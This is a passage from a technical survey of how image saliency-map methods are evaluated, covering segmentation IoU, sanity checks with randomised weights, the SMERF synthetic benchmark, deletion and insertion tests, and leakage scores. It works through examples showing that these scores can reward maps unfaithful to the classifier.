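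Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, did the same for grids of four photographs, two of which show the class in question. They define precision as the share of positive saliency that falls on those two photographs. The table gives α for the rankings of eight methods by precision.

| Photographs in the grid | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
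| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that their scores are reliable in most cases. By the 0.65 rule, that is true of ResNet50 except on the dogs, but precision on VGG11 never reaches 0.65. The ranking of methods also changes with the network. On the ImageNet grids, LIME had the best mean precision for ResNet50 but only the fifth best for VGG11. A comparison on one network is therefore not enough to rank saliency methods in general.

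High agreement doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. Fresz and colleagues also computed sensitivity, the share of the saliency on photographs of the right class that is positive. On the mountain dogs, its α for ResNet50 was 0.98, although the maps barely distinguished the breeds. A map with no negative values always gets a sensitivity of 100%, wherever its saliency lies, so the high agreement probably reflects which methods produce mostly positive values. Different scores also ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on every score.

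In a segmentation test, the tester can compute α separately for each segmenter. If α is high with a plain threshold but close to zero with GrabCut, the ranking of methods is no longer consistent across photographs once GrabCut has processed the maps. A ranking based on the GrabCut averages is then a poor guide to which method to use on a new photograph.

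## What a high score says about the classifier

A saliency map that beats the Gaussian blob with several segmenters contains information about the object's outline. It may not show what the classifier used, because a classifier can usually identify an object from only part of it, and sometimes from the background alone.

### A dog's face and a boat's water

Suppose a photograph shows a dog that covers 10,000 pixels, including 2,000 for its face, and the classifier responds only to the face. In another photograph, a boat covers 5,000 pixels and the water covers 20,000, and the classifier responds only to the water. A faithful map marks the dog's face in the first photograph and the water in the second, while an unfaithful one marks the whole dog and the whole boat.

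| Photograph | Map | Precision | Recall | Object IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Face (faithful) | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Dog | Whole dog (unfaithful) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boat | Water (faithful) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boat | Whole boat (unfaithful) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The blob's 2016 average of 46% is higher than the IoU of either faithful map. GrabCut may help the face map by extending the mask to a body of the same colour. If it does, the face map and the whole-dog map get nearly the same score, although only one of them is right about the classifier. GrabCut can't help the water map, because all the seeds from that map lie on the water.

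Both cases occur in practice. *What You See is What You Classify* shows maps for a network fine-tuned on Pascal VOC. The paper's own method often marks only the heads of animals, probably because most training photographs show the head unobstructed. For one photograph of a train, all the methods compared mark the tracks as well as the train. For a photograph of a boat, Grad-CAM puts all the saliency on the water, while iGOS++, which fits a mask to each image by optimisation, marks mostly the boat. The two maps explain the same output of the same network. iGOS++ would get the higher IoU on this photograph, but we can't tell from the IoU which map describes the network correctly.

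Maruf, Daw and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Discriminative Regions*, tried to measure the gap between the evidence and the whole object. They divided each object in VOC into a "discriminative" region, where the class activation map exceeds 0.25, and the rest. In their example of a bird, the discriminative region is mostly the head. They then measured how much of each region different maps recover:

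| Map | Mean IoU (%) | Recall, discriminative region (%) | Recall, rest of the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 43.7 | 93.8 | 43.7 |
| Gradient map | 37.7 | 75.4 | 55.6 |
| Gradient map with superpixels | 49.0 | 80.9 | 61.8 |

The gradient map with superpixels recovers more of the bird's body and has the highest IoU. This makes it the best outline of the three, but it is a better explanation only if the classifier used the body. The division into regions can't show whether it did, because that division comes from the class activation map. Testing whether the classifier needs the head requires changing the photograph and checking whether the output changes.

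### Starting from a different class

Mahendran and Vedaldi based their claim that the maps barely depend on the class being explained on an experiment in which they ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house. They kept the forward pass's record of active ReLUs and pooling switches fixed, then started the signal from the most active unit, from a random other unit, and from a random positive mixture of all units. They did this with SaliNet, DeSaliNet and DeConvNet, once from the last pooling layer and once from the final layer, which has one unit per class.

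The maps hardly differed, particularly those from the final layer. This is a judgement by eye on one example in the main paper, with no measure of similarity. In other photographs, SaliNet and DeSaliNet picked out the foreground object. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that these methods emphasise whatever object the network detected on the forward pass, regardless of which class unit the signal starts from.

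This can happen in a small invented network with three hidden units, which respond to the dog's head, the dog's body and the wall behind the dog. Saliency is the magnitude of the derivative, as in Simonyan's map. On this photograph the wall unit is inactive, so its ReLU blocks the gradient during backpropagation.

| | Head | Body | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "dog" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight for "boat" | −1 | −2 | 4 |
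| Saliency for "dog" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Saliency for "boat" | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Thresholding either map just above zero outlines the dog perfectly, even though the head and body are both evidence against "boat". The record of the forward pass removes the wall from both maps, and taking magnitudes removes the signs that would have distinguished the classes.

A segmentation test with one object per photograph can't detect this problem because it compares only one map with one ground-truth mask, and the map for "boat" would get the same IoU as the map for "dog". A simple check is to score the map for an absent class as well. If the IoU hardly falls, the score has little to do with the class.

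Photographs that contain several classes allow a stricter check. *What You See is What You Classify* masked VOC photographs with the map for one class and measured the probability that VGG-16 assigned to another class. The table shows each method's results for photographs of dogs alongside its IoU. Explainer is the paper's own method, and RTIS is an adaptation of Dabkowski and Gal's method.

| Method | IoU (%) | Probability of "dog" with the dog map (%) | Probability of "dog" with the cat map (%) |
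|---|---|---|---|
| RTIS, adapted | 39.94 | 61.22 | 57.59 |
| Explainer | 38.04 | 57.60 | 5.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.78 | 41.88 | 8.23 |
| RISE | 28.62 | 45.12 | 23.72 |

Without any mask, the probability of "dog" is 58.00%. RTIS has the highest IoU of all the methods in the paper, but its cat map removes almost none of the evidence for "dog". Its masks are large, which probably explains both results. Even a mask that keeps the entire photograph has an IoU of 33.71%, higher than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's faint values lower its score because this IoU has no threshold, but a reader who ranked the methods by IoU would still prefer RTIS to Grad-CAM for telling cats from dogs.

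### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. They randomised its weights layer by layer, as Arun and colleagues later did, and compared each new map with the original. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomised can't help anyone find faults in the trained network.

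The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the test because their output changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, failed because their output showed no change however many layers were randomized. Yet in 2016 guided backpropagation, under the name DeSaliNet, came within 1.5 points of the gradient map's IoU on both networks, so the segmentation score barely distinguished a method that fails this test from one that passes it.

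In maps made with Integrated Gradients, or by multiplying each pixel's value by its derivative, the shape of a junco (a small bird) in a photograph stayed recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The magnitudes in the maps also kept a similar order, but the correlation between the original and new signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A segmentation test that uses only magnitudes discards the signs, so it misses this change.

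For some images, the pixel values alone explain why the map shows the object's shape. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the background is black and has the value 0. A map that multiplies each pixel value by a derivative is therefore 0 outside the digit, even if the network is untrained. Such a map could score well in a segmentation test without containing anything the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

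Later work partly confirms these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that doesn't modify gradients during backpropagation is sensitive to random weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as essentially edge detectors.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the images. It used images containing both a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The gradient map and guided backpropagation both passed, because their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. According to the paper, this test gives no reason to prefer either method over the other. In the segmentation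 test, as in the sanity check, a photograph with a single object may hide a map's dependence on the network, because the trained network's map and an edge detector can both highlight that object.

Passing the test also proves less than some papers claim. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own maps, finds little similarity after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model responds to. But a program that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would also pass, since new weights would produce different noise. The test shows whether a map depends on the weights, but that dependence may be unrelated to the classifier's evidence.

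### Evidence known by construction

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) avoided the problem of unknown evidence by deciding in advance what the network should use. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of 64-by-64-pixel images with white objects in random places on a black background. An image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4, in any combination, including none, which gives 12 kinds of image.

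A rule assigns the labels, and Kim and colleagues trained a network to follow it. They used seven rules. Under the two simple rules, a single object determines the label, for example "1 if the large box is present". The five complex rules involve several objects. One of them reads:

- If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is missing, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

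The trained networks correctly classified 90% to 100% of new images of each kind, which is good evidence that they had learned the intended rules. The benchmark can therefore reproduce the boat and water case. If the label depends only on the large box, a map that perfectly outlines the letter is wrong.

Kim and colleagues computed IoU between the objects that the rule uses and the brightest pixels in the saliency map, keeping as many pixels as those objects cover. Because IoU can miss saliency on the wrong object, they also measured the share of the total saliency that lies on the relevant objects. In their example, the relevant object has a saliency value of 1, an irrelevant one has 0.8, and the background is almost dark. The IoU is 100%, but 24% of the saliency lies on the irrelevant object. For both scores, they count values above 0.5 as correct.

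They tested 15 variants of ten saliency methods, with these results:

- Under the simple rules, most methods averaged above 0.5 on both scores. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation did not. The gradient map had passed Adebayo's test, so passing it is no guarantee that a map finds the evidence.
- Adding irrelevant objects to an image lowered the share of saliency on the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same.
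- Under the complex rules, every method averaged below 0.5 on IoU. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image, narrowly reached 0.5 on the share of saliency.
- Under the complex rule above, 13 of the 15 variants did worst on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The letter is irrelevant there, yet most methods gave it more saliency than the box.

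Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds lowered the results further. Kim and colleagues suggest that SMERF gives a rough upper limit for how well a method will do on real images. This is plausible but unproven, since a network trained on white boxes may differ from a photograph classifier in ways other than the difficulty of its task.

High accuracy shows that changing the letter doesn't change the network's label when the large box is present, but changing it might still raise or lower the network's score a little. Some of the saliency on the letter could then be faithful. Measuring how much the score changes would settle this. The version of the grid test with unconnected classifiers avoids the problem, because photographs in the other cells can't affect the score.

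### Deletion tests

With ordinary photographs, nobody can choose the evidence in advance, so testers remove parts of the photograph and watch the output. A deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Set the most salient pixels to black, a few at a time, and run the classifier after each step.
3. Plot the probability of the class against the number of deleted pixels, and compute the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means that the output fell quickly.

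An insertion test starts from a black or blurred image and adds the most salient pixels first, so a large area is good.

In the dog example, deleting the 2,000 pixels that rank highest in the face map removes the whole face. The whole-dog map gives all 10,000 dog pixels the same value, so if the program deletes ties in random order, the first 2,000 deletions remove only about 400 pixels of the face. The faithful map should therefore do better on this test, which reverses the ranking by IoU. It should also do better for the boat, since deleting the boat leaves all the water in place.

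These predictions assume that the output falls only because evidence is missing. But a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may mistake a patch for another object. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) tested how much this matters with three sets of images and five networks. The baselines included an edge detector and a map of random values, which should rank last under any reasonable score.

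| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into a blurred image (higher is better) | Their own score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.707 | 0.562 |
| Gradient | 0.293 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.786 | 0.477 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.564 | 0.315 |
| Random values | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.281 |

Random values do about as well as Grad-CAM under deletion. They came last in only 2 of the 15 combinations of images and network under deletion, but in 12 under insertion into a blurred image and in all 15 under the new score.

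For that score, Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel value by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that increases the network's error. They then undo the changes, starting with the most salient pixels, and see how quickly the probability recovers. The probability moved in the expected direction in 97% of steps, compared with 65% for deletion, so small changes seem to avoid the problem of strange images.

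The new score probably favours gradient maps, however. If $L$ is the network's error, $X_i$ the value of pixel $i$ and $\epsilon$ the size of the change, then

$$\text{increase in } L \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_i} \right|$$

Undoing the change at a pixel removes its term from the sum, so ranking the pixels by the magnitude of their derivative gives the fastest recovery. A gradient map ranks them in almost the same way. SmoothGrad and the gradient map came first and second, and part of their lead may come from this choice of test.

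Retraining is another way to deal with unfamiliar images. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAR, a test that removes the most salient pixels from the data, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining makes the gaps familiar to the network, but it also changes the weights. The retrained network may use different information, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original network.

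### Deletion and leakage in segmentation models

Sakib and colleagues' own benchmark, published in March 2026, applies deletion to networks that segment photographs. The saliency maps explain why such a network labels a region as "boat", and the benchmark scores them without using a segmenter to turn them into masks. It uses the ground-truth mask only to define the region to explain.

Let $s$ be the average probability of the class over that region. The tester covers the most salient fifth of the pixels inside the region with an average value and calls the new probability $s_{\text{in}}$. Covering the most salient fifth outside the region instead gives $s_{\text{out}}$. The benchmark reports

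$$\text{target drop} = \frac{s - s_{\text{in}}}{s}, \qquad \text{off-target drop} = \frac{s - s_{\text{out}}}{s}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{|\text{off-target drop}|}{|\text{target drop}|}$$

If $s$ falls from 0.80 to 0.50 in the target case and to 0.76 in the off-target case, the target drop is 0.375, the off-target drop is 0.05 and the leakage is about 0.13. Sakib and colleagues regard a large target drop and little leakage as good.

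They compared four methods on Pascal VOC and SBD, another set of photographs with masks, using three networks. The grid method, which covers squares of a grid in turn and records how far $s$ falls, had the largest target drop and the smallest off-target drop. Their new method combines this map with a gradient-based one. The combined map had a larger target drop than the gradient-based map alone in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC. The grid method has an advantage because it builds its map from the quantity that the test measures, and the combined method inherits part of it.

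Leakage is harder to interpret because the off-target drop measures both the quality of the map and the network's dependence on the object's surroundings. If the network uses the water to label the boat, a faithful map marks the water, and covering the water lowers $s$. The benchmark counts this drop as leakage, so it penalises the map for showing what the network used.

Dividing by $s$ can also distort the averages. For the gradient-based map on VOC, the absolute off-target drop averaged about 2.57 with one network, compared with 0.27 and 0.12 with the other two. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so values above 1 mean that covering the surroundings more than doubled $s$, which is possible only if $s$ was originally below 0.5. A few photographs with a low original $s$ could therefore account for most of the average.

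### When the segmentation score is the right one

*What You See is What You Classify* defends segmentation scores while accepting much of the criticism. It concedes that a good map should cover only what matters to the classifier, such as a face instead of a whole body, but argues that several scores taken together still allow a standardised comparison. Besides IoU, it reports pixel accuracy, the mean absolute error and a score that takes the classifier into account:

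$$\text{Sal} = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p$$

Here $a$ is the average value of the map, and $p$ is the probability that, after masking, the classifier gives to the classes present. Lower is better, so the score rewards small maps that preserve the output.

The combination is better than IoU alone, but it doesn't produce one ranking. On VOC, pixel accuracy and the mean absolute error add up to 100%, so they give the same information. IoU and the Sal score rank the best and worst methods in nearly opposite order. With VGG-16, iGOS++ has the best Sal score of the six methods (−1.88) and the lowest IoU (24.05%), while RTIS has the worst Sal score (−0.31) and the highest IoU. The ground-truth mask itself has a Sal score of −0.98, which is worse than Grad-CAM's −1.41. The reader still has to decide whether the goal is a small sufficient region or a complete outline.

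The defence works best if all the maps explain the same classifier and the tester has checked that this classifier relies on evidence from the object. The tester can check this by covering the background in one copy of the image and the object in another. If the output stays about the same with the background covered but changes with the object covered, saliency on the background is probably a fault of the map. Precision is then informative, but low recall may only mean that the classifier needs just part of the object. Both covered images are unusual, so the check has the same weakness as a deletion test.

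The defence fails for comparisons between different classifiers. Kim and colleagues point out that the usual tests don't separate the correctness of the explanation from the correctness of the model. If someone retrains a classifier to recognise boats by their hulls instead of the water, the same saliency method will get a higher IoU without becoming any more faithful.

If the purpose is to find objects, faithfulness to the classifier doesn't matter, and the segmentation score measures what the user wants. Maruf and colleagues use maps to produce training masks for segmentation networks, so a map that leaves out an object's body is faulty even if the classifier never used the body. The same is true when Somani and Prasad use a map to prompt Segment Anything.

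Nieradzik and colleagues argue against using masks as ground truth because a mask marks the regions that a network should use, whereas a saliency map should show the regions that it does use. This objection applies in full when the purpose is to find faults in a classifier. Users hope to discover faults such as reliance on water or train tracks, but a map that reveals this reliance gets a lower score.
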